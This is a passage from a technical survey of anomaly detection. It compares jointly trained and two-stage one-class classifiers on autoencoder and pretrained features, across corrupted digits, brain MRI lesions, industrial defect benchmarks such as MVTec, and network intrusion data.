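With $r=0.5$, AUC fell less than 0.02 from its peak on 42 of 47 datasets. With the limit effectively removed, it fell more than 0.02 on 14 of them. But the mean final AUC at $r=0.5$ was within 0.001 of the kernel score's mean AUC, so on average the trained network added almost nothing to AUC.

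## Corrupted digits and brain scans: separate against joint training

Nguyen and Ngo's tests do not show whether joint training beats a two-stage detector, because their separate autoencoder was probably undertrained. Pinon and colleagues made a closer comparison by training the same kind of autoencoder with and without guidance from an OC-SVM, then fitting an OC-SVM to the codes in both cases. Their guided version, OgAE, solves the exact OC-SVM problem during training, whereas AE-1SVM had to approximate the Gaussian kernel with random features.

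### An exact boundary in every batch

Each training step goes as follows:

1. Encode a batch of $n$ normal items (100 in these experiments) and split the codes into two halves.
2. Solve the OC-SVM's dual problem on the first half, which gives the weights $\alpha_j$ and the offset $\rho$.
3. Find the codes in the second half that fall outside this boundary.
4. Adjust the encoder and decoder to reduce

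$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|x_i-\hat{x}_i\|^2+\lambda\sum_{i>n/2}\max\Big(0,\ \rho-\sum_{j\le n/2}\alpha_j\,k(z_j,z_i)\Big).$$

The second sum penalises each normal code that the classifier wrongly rejects, in proportion to how far it falls short of the boundary. The split matters because an OC-SVM accepts nearly all the codes it was fitted to, so those codes would produce almost no penalty. After training, a final OC-SVM fitted to the codes of all the normal items computes the scores.

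Training can reduce the penalty in two ways. The compactor keeps the boundary fixed and pulls the rejected codes inside it. The expander keeps the rejected codes fixed and moves the codes that define the boundary, so that it grows to include the rejected ones. The expander needs the derivatives of $\alpha$ and $\rho$ with respect to the codes, which requires differentiating through the solution of the OC-SVM problem. The weights $\beta_1$ for the expander and $\beta_2$ for the compactor add up to 1.

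In the earlier example with training codes 1, 2 and 3, a held-out normal code at 4 has a kernel sum of 0.154, below the required 0.483, so its penalty is 0.330. If the compactor moves it to 3.5, the penalty falls to 0.145. If the expander instead moves the training code 3 to 3.5 and the OC-SVM is solved again, the penalty for the code at 4 falls to 0.113.

The penalty does not act on codes already inside the boundary, whereas Deep SVDD draws every code towards one point. But identical codes would have zero penalty, so only the reconstruction error prevents all the codes from becoming identical. The exact solution is also for a batch of only 50 codes. With the chosen $\nu=0.03$, at most one of them can lie outside the boundary, so the boundary will vary a good deal from batch to batch.

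### Threes and eights under new corruptions

The digit test uses MNIST-C, a version of MNIST with 15 kinds of corruption. Pinon and colleagues trained on 3s that were clean, motion-blurred or shifted. They tested on 3s and 8s that were striped, brightened or reduced to their edges. They chose the 8 as the anomaly because it can look much like a 3. They used different corruptions for training and testing because the detectors performed similarly when the corruptions were the same.

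| Detector | AUC |
|---|---|
| Autoencoder, reconstruction error | 0.56 |
| Autoencoder with separate OC-SVM | 0.54 |
| Deep SVDD, two variants | 0.51 and 0.52 |
| Variational autoencoder trained jointly with SVDD | 0.59 |
| OgAE | 0.59 |

All of these results are poor. Even at 0.59, the detector ranks 41% of the pairs of 3s and 8s in the wrong order. All the test images, including the 3s, are corrupted differently from the training images, and this probably changes the codes more than the difference between the digits does. A threshold set on the training 3s would likely reject most test images, whichever digit they show.

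The 0.05 difference between OgAE and the separate OC-SVM is the most direct evidence here for joint training. With about 36,000 test images, the difference is too large to come from the choice of images. But Pinon and colleagues selected every method's settings on validation images that included labelled 8s. They chose from 30 combinations of settings for the separate OC-SVM. For OgAE, they also chose from four values of $\lambda$ and about 30 schedules for balancing the expander and compactor, so the labels could help OgAE more.

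Joint training alone did not ensure better detection, since both Deep SVDD variants performed worse than the plain autoencoder's reconstruction error. Pinon and colleagues point out that this agrees with *MedIAnomaly*, which compared thirty methods on seven medical datasets and found that a basic autoencoder sometimes outperformed all the newer ones. OgAE also took 465 seconds to train, compared with 39 to 64 for the other methods.

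### Brain scans from other machines

For the second experiment, Pinon and colleagues used magnetic resonance scans of 75 healthy people with an average age of 38. They trained on 80% of this group and used the rest to decide when to stop training. One test set contains brain tumours, which are large and varied. The other contains small vascular lesions in 60 patients from three hospitals, with an average age of 70. All the scans are T1 scans, which make these small lesions hard to see. Most earlier studies also used FLAIR scans, where the lesions appear bright.

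The detectors in the OC-SVM family work on patches of 15 by 15 pixels. Their siamese autoencoder trains to produce similar codes for pairs of patches from the same place in two people's brains. A separate OC-SVM for each place in the brain then learns which codes are normal there. Sliding the patch across the scan one pixel at a time gives a map of anomaly scores.

At the patient level, the researchers reduced each map to a single number and tested whether patients scored higher than 60 healthy controls of the same age. At the voxel level, they tested whether the points inside a patient's lesions scored higher than the rest of the brain.

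An earlier version of the paper, which did not include the tumours, reports these results for the small lesions. The last column is the area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average share of flagged voxels that belong to a lesion. Random scores would give 0.007, because lesions fill about 0.7% of the volume.

| Detector | Patient-level AUC | Voxel-level AUC | Voxel-level precision-recall area |
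|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder with skip connections | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.005 |
| Restoration with a transformer | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.008 |
| Separate training, one OC-SVM per place | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.017 |
| Separate training, one OC-SVM per patient | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.004 |
| OgAE, one OC-SVM per place | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.066 |

The separately trained detector best distinguishes patients from controls, though its lead is statistically significant only over the patient-specific version. At locating lesions, it matches OgAE on AUC but has only a quarter of OgAE's precision-recall area. AUC counts every pair of voxels equally, while precision-recall area depends mostly on the highest-scoring voxels, and more of these are lesion voxels with OgAE. OgAE is still far from usable on its own, since an average precision of 0.066 means that more than nine in ten flagged voxels are false alarms.

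The latest version of the paper adds a diffusion model, which adds noise to a scan, removes it using the original scan as a guide, and compares the result with the original. The diffusion model and OgAE are the two best methods for locating the small lesions, but the diffusion model clearly performs best on tumours, possibly because it uses the whole slice, whereas a small patch in the middle of a large tumour contains no healthy tissue for comparison. OgAE is faster. It trained in 7.5 hours, compared with 13 for the diffusion model, and scoring took 3.2 minutes, compared with 5 hours.

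### Separating patients without finding lesions

The autoencoder with skip connections has a patient-level AUC of 0.98, yet it gives lesions lower scores than healthy tissue more often than not. Both results are possible because the patient-level test compares different scans, while the voxel-level test compares points within one scan. If the patients' scanners raised every score in the map by the same amount, the patients would rank above the controls, but the order of the voxels within each scan would not change.

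The patients and controls come from different public datasets, so the two groups probably differ in more than their lesions. Matching them by age removes one alternative explanation, but differences in scanner, settings and image processing remain possible explanations. Pinon and colleagues suggest that some models may have picked up confounding features or abnormalities that the clinicians did not mark.

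How they reduced each map to one number strengthens this suspicion. After excluding the fluid-filled ventricles, they took the anomaly level that only 2% of voxels exceed. In a patient with lesions in 0.7% of the brain, that level comes from healthy tissue even if the map is perfect. Using the mean or the median instead hardly changed the results. A median barely responds to lesions this small, so whatever separates the groups must affect much of the brain.

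The patient-specific OC-SVM's AUC of 0.09 supports the same conclusion. It means that controls scored higher than patients in 91% of patient-control pairs, a strong and consistent difference between the groups, although Pinon and colleagues treat the result as a failure. They attribute it to the detector responding to the ventricles and the brain's outer surface, perhaps because of errors in aligning the scans.

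A fairer patient-level test would use healthy controls scanned on the same machines as the patients. If that isn't possible, one could test whether a detector separates two groups of healthy people scanned on different machines. If it separates them with an AUC near 0.98, its success with patients is weak evidence that it detects disease.

### Where the improvement came from

Pinon and colleagues also varied the balance between expander and compactor on the small lesions. The table includes the AUC restricted to false-alarm rates below 30%, on a scale where chance appears to be 0.5.

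| Training | AUC | AUC below 30% false alarms | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compactor only | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.013 |
| Expander first, then both equally | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.066 |
| Expander first, then 60% expander | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.050 |
| 70% expander throughout | collapse | collapse | collapse |
| Expander only | collapse | collapse | collapse |

The compactor, the part most like Deep SVDD, pulls normal codes inside a boundary. Used alone, it gives about the same results as separate training. The gain therefore depends on the expander, which spreads the codes out, and not just on letting the OC-SVM influence the encoder.

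Too much expansion causes what Pinon and colleagues call kernel collapse, in which the codes are so far apart that the kernel value of any two is practically zero. An OC-SVM fitted to $N$ such codes gives each a weight of $1/N$ and sets $\rho=1/N$, while a new code has a kernel sum of zero. Every new item then gets the same score, $-1/N$, so the detector is as useless as it is after hypersphere collapse, the opposite failure.

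The schedule with 70% expander had tied for best on the digits, so settings that work well on one task can fail completely on another. This failure is easy to notice without labels because the map looks the same for every scan.

### Earlier two-stage results from the same group

Pinon, Trombetta and Lartizien (2023), in *One-Class SVM on siamese neural network latent space for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, had looked for the same vascular lesions using T1 and FLAIR scans together. A patient-specific OC-SVM, fitted to 500 random patches from the patient's own brain, had a voxel-level AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.52 for a separate OC-SVM for each brain location. On T1 scans alone, the patient-specific OC-SVM did worse, with an AUC of 0.32 compared with 0.62.

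The type of scan may explain the reversal. On FLAIR, a lesion is brighter than almost anything else in that brain, so it stands out from the patient's other tissue. On T1, it may resemble normal grey matter, so only a classifier that models what is normal at that location can detect it. The patient-specific version doesn't model this, but its reference data come from the same scanner and the same person, which should make it less sensitive to a change of scanner.

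The results by hospital fit this. The healthy scans came from a 1.5-tesla Siemens machine, and the patients' scans from three 3-tesla machines (Philips, Siemens and General Electric). The AUC of the patient-specific OC-SVM fell from 0.83 in Amsterdam to 0.76 in Utrecht, while that of the restoration method with a transformer fell from 0.76 to 0.58. Pinon and colleagues suggest that the Utrecht scans may differ more from the training scans, or that their method does badly when patients have few lesions. But they report the largest lesion volumes for Utrecht, so the second explanation doesn't work unless those figures are in the wrong order.

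Many of the false alarms were in the ventricles and near the brain's surface. Masking the fluid there raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.084 to 0.165. This gain was about as large as any from changing the detector, although most of the differences were not statistically significant.

*Brain Subtle Anomaly Detection Based on Auto-Encoders Latent Space Analysis* (Pinon, Dojat and colleagues, 2023) compared 124 newly diagnosed Parkinson's patients with 54 healthy people, all scanned on the same model of machine. Reconstruction error, an OC-SVM on the codes and a mixture model on the codes all reached a median score of about 0.65 on the whole brain. The score is the geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity at the best threshold for the test data. Guessing gives about 0.5, or somewhat more when the threshold is picked afterwards and each test has only 13 to 15 controls.

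So the codes did no better than reconstruction error. Two networks trained on labelled patients did even worse, scoring 0.55 to 0.60, probably because they had only about 40 people of each kind to learn from. Early Parkinson's disease leaves very faint traces on a scan, so it is harder to detect than vascular lesions. But a difference in scanners could also have made the vascular lesion task easier, which would be consistent with its much higher AUCs of 0.96 to 0.99.

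Photographs of materials gave mixed results too. In *Détection d'anomalies dans l'espace image ou l'espace latent d'auto-encodeurs par patch* (Pinon, Trombetta and Lartizien, 2023), replacing reconstruction error with an OC-SVM on the codes raised the pixel-level AUC on wood from 0.70 to 0.80. On carpet the AUC fell from 0.51 to 0.47, both near chance. A method that corrected unlikely codes before decoding them reached 0.79 on carpet, so the defects were detectable.

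The type of defect affected performance more than the choice between the two scores. On a measure that counts each defect equally regardless of size, the OC-SVM reached 0.94 for holes in wood and 0.49 for liquid stains. Pinon and colleagues think the detectors work best when a defect's contrast differs from the normal pattern. If so, carpet defects that hardly change the carpet's colour, such as cuts and metal fragments, would be difficult for all of them to detect.

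### New scanners, ages and thresholds

In a much larger benchmark, *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025) separated the effect of the scanner from that of the lesion. They trained detectors on scans of about 3,000 healthy people from six scanners, then compared stroke patients with lesions of similar size who were scanned on familiar or unfamiliar scanners. Most reconstruction-based methods marked large lesions less accurately on unfamiliar scanners. Methods that compare features from a pretrained network mostly stayed as accurate, but they were poor at finding small lesions. One of them, PatchCore, is in effect a two-stage detector with a nearest-neighbour classifier. None used an OC-SVM, so we can only guess that Pinon and colleagues' detectors would follow the same pattern.

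Lesion size affected detection more than the scanner did. The performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar scanners was narrower for small lesions, mainly because the detectors did badly on both.

When Frotscher and colleagues cut the training set to 92 healthy people, the accuracy of all but one of the methods they retrained stayed almost the same. Pinon and colleagues' results may therefore have suffered less from having only 75 volunteers than from using scans from a single site. The benchmark did not test this directly, since it varied the number of people but not the number of scanners.

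Among healthy people, every detector raised more false alarms with age, and more for men than for women. Pinon and colleagues saw a similar age effect in their maps, where detectors trained on younger people marked the enlarged ventricles of older people as abnormal. Age-matched controls keep this from distorting the comparison between groups, but they don't stop a detector from flagging a healthy 70-year-old's scan.

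A fixed threshold also transfers poorly to new data. Frotscher and colleagues set their threshold on scans with several kinds of lesion, and the false-alarm rate still differed widely between three groups of healthy people. The AUC does not show this problem because it is calculated without a fixed threshold. The researchers suggest adapting the threshold to the scanner, the protocol or the person's age and sex. In practice, this would mean collecting healthy scans at each new site before using the detector there.

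## The same classifier on different features: image classes and factory defects

Pinon and colleagues changed how the OC-SVM took part in training the autoencoder. In *Learning and Evaluating Representations for Deep One-Class Classification*, Sohn, Li and colleagues (2020) kept the classifier and changed the task the network learns its features from. This raised the AUC on photographs of cats and dogs from 0.57 to 0.90.

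### Learning features without reconstruction

Sohn and colleagues used five image collections: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (with its classes merged into 20 groups), clothing, cats and dogs, and portraits. They treated one class at a time as normal and the others as anomalies. In the portraits, the anomalies were people wearing glasses. The second stage was either a kernel density estimate or an OC-SVM with a Gaussian kernel, and they used the same rule to set $\gamma$ throughout.

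Four networks of the same design trained on the normal class alone, each with a different task:

- The denoising autoencoder restores images from disturbed copies.
- Rotation prediction turns each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network has to name the angle. To do this for a dog, it has to recognise something like a head or legs.
- Contrastive learning makes two altered versions of each image by cropping, flipping, blurring and changing colours. The network learns to give the two versions similar features and other images different ones.
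- Contrastive learning with an augmented distribution also treats the rotated copies of an image as different images, so the network has to separate an upright dog from the same dog on its side.

For an image with altered versions $x'$ and $x''$, the contrastive loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{\phi(x')\cdot\phi(x'')/\tau}}{e^{\phi(x')\cdot\phi(x'')/\tau}+\sum_{i=1}^{M-1}e^{\phi(x')\cdot\phi(x_i)/\tau}},$$

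where $\phi$ is a feature vector scaled to length 1, the $x_i$ are the other images in a batch of $M$, and $\tau$ sets how strongly the most similar images count.

Two further networks were not trained on the normal class. One was trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and the other had random weights. The table gives the OC-SVM's AUC on each set of features. The mean weights each collection by its number of classes, so CIFAR-100 has almost half the weight.

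| Features | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Clothing | Cats and dogs | Portraits | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.612 | 0.596 | 0.898 | 0.507 | 0.571 | 0.665 |
| Denoising autoencoder | 0.834 | 0.752 | 0.939 | 0.573 | 0.668 | 0.804 |
| ImageNet classifier | 0.800 | 0.837 | 0.918 | 0.745 | 0.814 | 0.840 |
| Contrastive | 0.890 | 0.824 | 0.939 | 0.877 | 0.835 | 0.869 |
| Rotation prediction | 0.908 | 0.828 | 0.946 | 0.837 | 0.658 | 0.871 |
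| Contrastive, augmented distribution | 0.925 | 0.865 | 0.948 | 0.896 | 0.845 | 0.899 |

The autoencoder has the lowest mean score of the trained networks, but its gap to the best varies widely between datasets. On clothing it is within 0.01 of the best, but even random weights reach 0.898 there, so that dataset is a weak test of the features. On cats and dogs it scores close to chance. The ImageNet network does well on that task, which Sohn and colleagues attribute to the closely related classes in ImageNet.

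The training task explains only part of the progress since the earlier detectors. Perera and Patel's SVDD on ordinary autoencoder codes had an AUC of 0.636 on CIFAR-10, whereas the autoencoder here reaches 0.834. That difference of about 0.2 is twice the gap between the autoencoder and the best features in this experiment. It probably comes from a better network and longer training, which must also account for part of the lead over Deep SVDD's 0.648.

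Sohn and colleagues chose settings such as the learning rate using 500 normal images and 500 anomalies from CIFAR-10, then used the same settings for the other collections. The CIFAR-10 scores are therefore somewhat inflated, and the scores on the other collections are a fairer test.

### Why pixels favour the background

An autoencoder's code records large variations in brightness first, and in photographs of animals these variations often come from the background. Suppose a grey image of 64 by 64 pixels has a background that fills 70% of it and varies in brightness by 0.2 from image to image. Leaving this variation out of the code adds $0.7\times4{,}096\times0.2^2=115$ to the squared error. If the face fills 5% of the image and its pixels vary by 0.3, leaving it out adds only 18. A short code will therefore record the background before the face. Fur and other textures also cover large areas,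 so the code records them before the small details that identify the animal.

Contrastive training removes much of this incentive. Because the two versions of an image differ in colour and cropping, the exact green of a lawn is a poor clue that they belong together. Such features may therefore miss an anomaly that differs only in colour. Rotation prediction gives little incentive to encode glasses, because the face already shows which way up the image is, and on the portraits these features did slightly worse than the autoencoder's.

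### Keeping the features and changing the classifier

Earlier rotation-based detectors used the network's own output as the score. An upright image counted as normal if the network assigned a high probability to its being upright. Sohn and colleagues instead fitted a kernel density estimate to the same network's features, which raised the mean AUC from 0.831 to 0.866.

The portraits show why this helps. A face with glasses is as clearly upright as one without, so the network's confidence gave an AUC of 0.514. The features still contained some information about the glasses, and the density estimate reached 0.774. On cats and dogs, the AUC rose only from 0.861 to 0.864.

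Adding several layers between the features and the rotation output raised the mean further, to 0.882. These layers, called a projection head, are discarded after training. The last layers of a network tend to keep only the information useful for its training task, so adding a head lets the features before it retain more.

The choice among sensible one-class classifiers mattered much less. On the best features, the OC-SVM averaged 0.899, and the kernel density estimate and a single Gaussian each averaged 0.898. The OC-SVM and the density estimate are almost the same method here, because the default $\nu$ of 0.5 makes at least half the training images support vectors.

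A linear OC-SVM depends more on the choice of features than one with a Gaussian kernel. It reached 0.867 on the best features but only 0.629 on the autoencoder's, where the Gaussian kernel reached 0.804. Erfani and colleagues' finding that a linear boundary was enough on learned features therefore doesn't hold for every network.

### Features that spread too evenly

The contrastive loss pushes the images in a batch apart, even though they all belong to the normal class. In the limit of very large batches, the best solution spreads the normal features evenly over the sphere of length-1 vectors. The density of normal features is then the same everywhere, so it cannot distinguish an anomaly from a normal item.

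On a circle, for example, 100 evenly spread normal images are 3.6 degrees apart, so any anomaly lies within 1.8 degrees of one of them. Suppose training must also place three rotated copies of each image on the circle. The upright images can then occupy just a quarter of it, and the point opposite the middle of that quarter is 135 degrees from the nearest upright image. Anomalies can now land away from the normal images, though they won't necessarily do so.

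Xiao and colleagues could still detect anomalies when codes were spread evenly over a sphere, because an anomaly's code could lie inside or outside the sphere. Sohn and colleagues scale every feature vector to length 1, so the vectors of anomalies lie on the same sphere as those of normal data.

Batch sizes on CIFAR-10 ranged from 8 to 512 images. With large batches, ordinary contrastive features taken after the projection head were only slightly better than chance. With batches below 16, the features were less spread out, but the network learned too little. A batch size of 32 worked best. Across batch sizes and both kinds of contrastive training, the AUC rose as the features became less evenly spread, with a correlation of 0.91 for features after the head and 0.77 for those before it. General-purpose contrastive learning usually benefits from very large batches, so a network better at separating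 many classes may be worse for a one-class boundary.

Augmentation also reduces the number of images needed to train the network. On CIFAR-10, contrastive features learned with the augmented distribution from 100 images matched those of the ImageNet network. Rotation prediction needed 250 images to do the same, and ordinary contrastive learning needed 1,000. In all these tests, the classifier on top still used all 5,000 normal images.

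### Anomalies in the training images

Sohn and colleagues also replaced 0.5% to 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images with unlabelled anomalies. When both the network and the classifier trained on the contaminated set, every method's AUC fell as the share of anomalies grew. Rotation prediction was somewhat more robust than contrastive learning at 5% and 10%.

The Gaussian-kernel OC-SVM and the kernel density estimate were the best classifiers on clean data but were less robust to heavy contamination than a single Gaussian or a linear OC-SVM. A kernel method fits the data locally, so a few similar anomalies can make it accept the small region around them. A single Gaussian fits one mean and one covariance to all the data, and a few anomalies can shift these only slightly.

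In another version, the network trained on the contaminated images, but the classifier trained on just 50 or 100 images known to be normal. Contrastive features improved as the contamination increased. The network learns to push different images apart, so training on anomalies helps it separate them from normal items. Rotation features still got worse, because the rotation task gives normal images and anomalies the same four labels. A user with a large unchecked archive could therefore train a contrastive network on all of it and check only a small sample for the classifier, provided the two are trained in separate stages. The benefit may be smaller for anomalies unlike those in the archive.

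### Factory defects in 2020

MVTec AD is a collection of photographs for detecting manufacturing defects. It has ten kinds of object, such as bottles and cables, and five textures, such as leather. Each category has about 241 normal training images. Because this is too few to learn features of whole images, Sohn and colleagues trained on patches of 32 by 32 pixels. They scored overlapping patches with a kernel density estimate and used the highest patch score as the image's score.

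| Features and score | Image AUC | Pixel AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation, network's own output | 0.710 | 0.756 |
| Rotation, density estimate | 0.835 | 0.926 |
| Rotation with projection head, density estimate | 0.863 | 0.930 |
| Contrastive, density estimate | 0.802 | 0.856 |
| Contrastive with augmented distribution, density estimate | 0.865 | 0.904 |

Replacing the network's own output helped much more on factory defects than on image classes. A scratch doesn't change a bottle's orientation, so the network's confidence about rotation is poor evidence of a scratch.

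The best image AUCs were 0.89 on objects and about 0.82 on textures. Leather has no natural upright position, so the network learns little about it by predicting rotations. When Sohn and colleagues randomly rotated the CIFAR-10 training images, the AUC for rotation prediction fell to 0.607 for the same reason. The defect tests include no autoencoder, so they cannot show whether reconstruction also produces worse features for defects.

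### Pretrained features on MVTec

Since then, most work on defect detection has moved to features from large pretrained networks. PatchCore, the nearest-neighbour detector from the brain-scan benchmark, keeps a sample of normal patch features in a memory bank. PaDiM fits a Gaussian to the features at each position in the image. Neither method trains the network on the normal data.

*A Comprehensive Library* (2025) tested many detectors under one protocol and reported an image AUC on MVTec of 0.988 for PatchCore and 0.545 for DRAEM, which learns to reconstruct images with artificial defects. But Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All*, list DRAEM at 0.823 even with images from all categories ranked together, so the lower figure reflects the training set-up more than reconstruction.

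A newer pretrained network doesn't always give a better detector. *ADPretrain* (2025) used features from DINOv2, a general vision network trained without labels. It reports 0.955 for PatchCore and 0.956 for PaDiM with the medium-sized version, and 0.976 and 0.987 with the large one. Further pretraining on examples of anomalies raised PatchCore to 0.990 with either size but hardly changed PaDiM. *MATCH* (2026) found that a small version of DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, did no better than an older network that needed less computation.

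Guo and colleagues' experiment is the closest modern counterpart to the 2020 one because they kept their detector fixed and changed the pretrained network that supplies its features. The table gives some of their image AUCs on MVTec at the same low resolution.

| Pretrained network | How it learned | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | Fills in the pixels of hidden patches | 0.973 |
| DeiT | ImageNet labels | 0.977 |
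| DINO | Gives altered versions of an image similar features | 0.992 |
| D-iGPT | Predicts another network's features | 0.992 |
| DINOv2 | Combines similar features with hidden patches | 0.993 |

The masked autoencoder MAE again comes last. Its AUC is only 0.02 lower than DINOv2's, but it ranks almost four times as many pairs of normal and defective images in the wrong order. Guo and colleagues attribute this to MAE being trained to predict pixels. D-iGPT's results support this explanation, since D-iGPT belongs to the same family of methods but predicts features instead.

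They also report that a network's ImageNet classification accuracy predicts its usefulness for anomaly detection, with an $R^2$ of 0.91. Across the eight networks in the low-resolution test that have figures for both, $R^2$ is only about 0.54. BEiTv2 classifies better than DINO but reaches only 0.977 on MVTec, so choosing a network by its ImageNet accuracy can lead to worse anomaly detection.

Some of the success on MVTec requires no learned features. Yi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?*, passed images through layers of random filters and measured the Mahalanobis distance from normal features at the same position. Their image AUC averaged 0.904 over MVTec and VisA, another defect collection. This is higher than Sohn and colleagues' best on MVTec alone, although the test sets differ. Comparing features at the same position probably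 helps a great deal, because many objects in MVTec appear in nearly the same place in every image.

That regularity is rare outside benchmarks. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaced MVTec's backgrounds with random textures, which lowered the scores of popular detectors by 1.7 to 16 percentage points and sometimes changed their ranking.

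### Harder defect benchmarks

*The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder dataset because the scores of the leading detectors on earlier datasets often differed by less than a percentage point. It includes transparent and overlapping objects, very small defects and changes of lighting. Detectors must mark the defective pixels, and the labels for the main test sets are private.

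*SuperAD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied nearest-neighbour scoring to DINOv2 features, using stored features from 16 normal images per category. *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) switched to DINOv3, processed the images in overlapping tiles and stored features from many more training images. The table compares pixel-level F1 scores. ISVL was the best entry in the 2025 competition and, unlike the other leaders here, reconstructs pretrained features.

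| Detector | F1, familiar lighting | F1, mixed lighting |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 0.037 | 0.034 |
| EfficientAD | 0.154 | 0.080 |
| SuperAD | 0.478 | 0.432 |
| ISVL | 0.538 | 0.514 |
| SuperADD | 0.574 | 0.544 |

PatchCore and SuperADD both use nearest neighbours, and much of the gap between them probably comes from the threshold rather than better features. AU-PRO, which measures how well the marked area covers each defect over a range of thresholds, is 0.605 for SuperAD, 0.587 for EfficientAD and 0.538 for PatchCore. SuperAD is only a little better by this measure, although its F1 is 13 times PatchCore's. Zhang and colleagues set a threshold for each category using labelled defects from the public test set. SuperADD instead sets every category's threshold by the same rule, multiplying a high quantile of the scores on held-out normal images by a constant.

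Even SuperADD often fails to detect very thin scratches, a single hair in fruit jelly, and missing parts, such as the contents of an empty vial. Missing parts are hard to detect by comparing patches because an empty patch may look like normal background. On cans, SuperADD's F1 drops from 0.116 to 0.004 under mixed lighting.

*Kaputt* (2025), a large collection of images of damaged items, is harder still. No anomaly detector or vision-language model exceeded an AUC of 0.57 on it. The items and their poses vary, and there are few undamaged images of the item being inspected. Even pretrained features that describe a box well may not distinguish a dent from a dent-shaped handle that is supposed to be there.

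### Where autoencoders remain useful

Many detectors still use reconstruction, but they reconstruct features instead of pixels. In *Template-Based Feature Aggregation Network for Industrial Anomaly Detection*, Luo, Yao and Yu (2026) prefer features because backgrounds are hard to reconstruct accurately and differences between pixels have little meaning. Their network reached an AUC of 0.987 on MVTec. Guo and colleagues' best version reached 0.999, and a plain version without any of their five additions already reached 0.987.

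A network that reconstructs features can still rebuild anomalies too well. Luo and colleagues found that a network could copy defective features, so their network rebuilds each image from the features of a normal template. Guo and colleagues randomly switch off units in the bottleneck during training, much as a denoising autoencoder corrupts its input.

An autoencoder can also compress pretrained features for a later classifier. *LACToS* (2026) reduces the features at each pixel to three numbers because the histograms it uses for scoring would need far too many samples in a larger space. For medical scans, *Q-Former Autoencoder* (2025) builds an autoencoder on frozen features from everyday photographs and reports leading results on four benchmarks. It acknowledges that frozen features limit what the network can learn about the scans.

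Autoencoders that work directly on pixels are still used where speed, memory and explaining each alarm matter. Ferrari, Zanarini and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line*, inspect strips of plastic vials with an autoencoder trained inside a GAN. The difference between the image and its reconstruction maps the suspected defect for the operator. They also note that reconstruction can be better at detecting some logical defects, where each part looks normal but the arrangement is wrong.

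They had 2,815,200 training patches, and they argue that a memory bank may grow too large for the computer on the production line. If each patch produced 1,024 vectors of 1,024 numbers, storing them all at four bytes per number would take about 12 terabytes. Keeping 1% would still take 118 gigabytes, and the graphics card on the line has 20 gigabytes of memory. But the patches come from only 782 strips photographed many times, so a much smaller sample might be enough, and storing one Gaussian per position would take the same space however many patches there were.

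The time limit is less of an obstacle to pretrained features than it used to be. The line allows 500 milliseconds for the 60 patches of each strip, so a detector must process 120 patches per second. Guo and colleagues' smallest detector processes 154 images per second on one consumer graphics card and 253 on a newer one. The vial inspectors use a different card, so the detector would have to be tested on the line to see whether it is fast enough.

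## Network intrusion: contaminated training data and false alarms

A network intrusion detector looks for attacks in a network's traffic. Many detectors classify flows, which are records that summarise the packets exchanged between two machines. Each flow consists of a few dozen numbers, such as duration and bytes sent. Tools that match traffic against known attacks miss new ones, so researchers also train detectors on normal traffic alone. In tests these often reach AUCs above 0.95. But AUC averages performance over all thresholds, so it doesn't measure how well a detector works at the single threshold a security team has to choose.

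### Feeding the OC-SVM's score to an autoencoder

OCSVM-AE, a detector from 2025, reverses the usual order of the two stages:

1. Fit an OC-SVM with a Gaussian kernel to the features of normal flows.
2. Add its score, the kernel sum minus $\rho$, to each flow's features.
3. Train an autoencoder to rebuild the extended list of features.
4. Flag a new flow if its reconstruction error exceeds the 95th percentile of the errors on held-out normal flows.

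Binbusayyis and Vaiyapuri (2021), in *Unsupervised deep learning approach for network intrusion detection*, had instead trained a convolutional autoencoder and an OC-SVM together.

The added score helps only if the autoencoder reconstructs it poorly for attacks, because the method does not penalise a low score itself.

The developers tested OCSVM-AE on a version of the UNSW-NB15 dataset, which contains simulated traffic with nine kinds of attack. The test set contained 22,953 normal flows and 4,753 attacks. The table includes LUNAR, a neural network that scores flows using a graph of nearest neighbours.

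| Detector | AUC | Attacks caught | Normal flows flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC-SVM, $\nu=0.5$ | 0.884 | 91.6% | 50.0% | 0.423 |
| OC-SVM, $\nu=0.15$ | 0.854 | 76.8% | 10.4% | 0.676 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.905 | 71.1% | 4.6% | 0.721 |
| Autoencoder | 0.963 | 81.5% | 4.7% | 0.786 |
| OCSVM-AE | 0.974 | 89.4% | 4.6% | 0.841 |
| LUNAR | 0.966 | 97.4% | 5.3% | 0.872 |

OCSVM-AE has the highest AUC, yet it misses about four times as many attacks as LUNAR at a similar false-alarm rate. The OC-SVM with $\nu=0.5$ has a higher AUC than the one with $\nu=0.15$, but it flags half of all normal traffic.

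The developers chose $\nu=0.15$ without using attack data. As $\nu$ rises, the average score of held-out normal flows first increases, because the boundary no longer has to stretch around outliers, and then levels off. They chose the value where the levelling off begins. The resulting F1 was almost as good as the 0.681 they got by tuning with labelled attacks. However, they had already used attack labels to select the 18 input features, so the detector did not rely on normal data alone.

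Which method did best depended on the kind of attack. On exploits, the OC-SVM alone had an AUC of 0.634, the autoencoder 0.966 and the combination 0.977. On shellcode, the figures were 0.996, 0.961 and 0.972. The combination beat the autoencoder on all nine kinds of attack, but the OC-SVM alone beat the combination on five of them. The combination's overall gain over the autoencoder, 0.011, is small next to the standard deviations over 30 runs, which were 0.04 for the autoencoder and 0.02 for the combination. Flagging a flow when either score is high, as Beggel and colleagues did with images, might make better use of the OC-SVM, though with more false alarms.

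### Reconstruction error or latent codes

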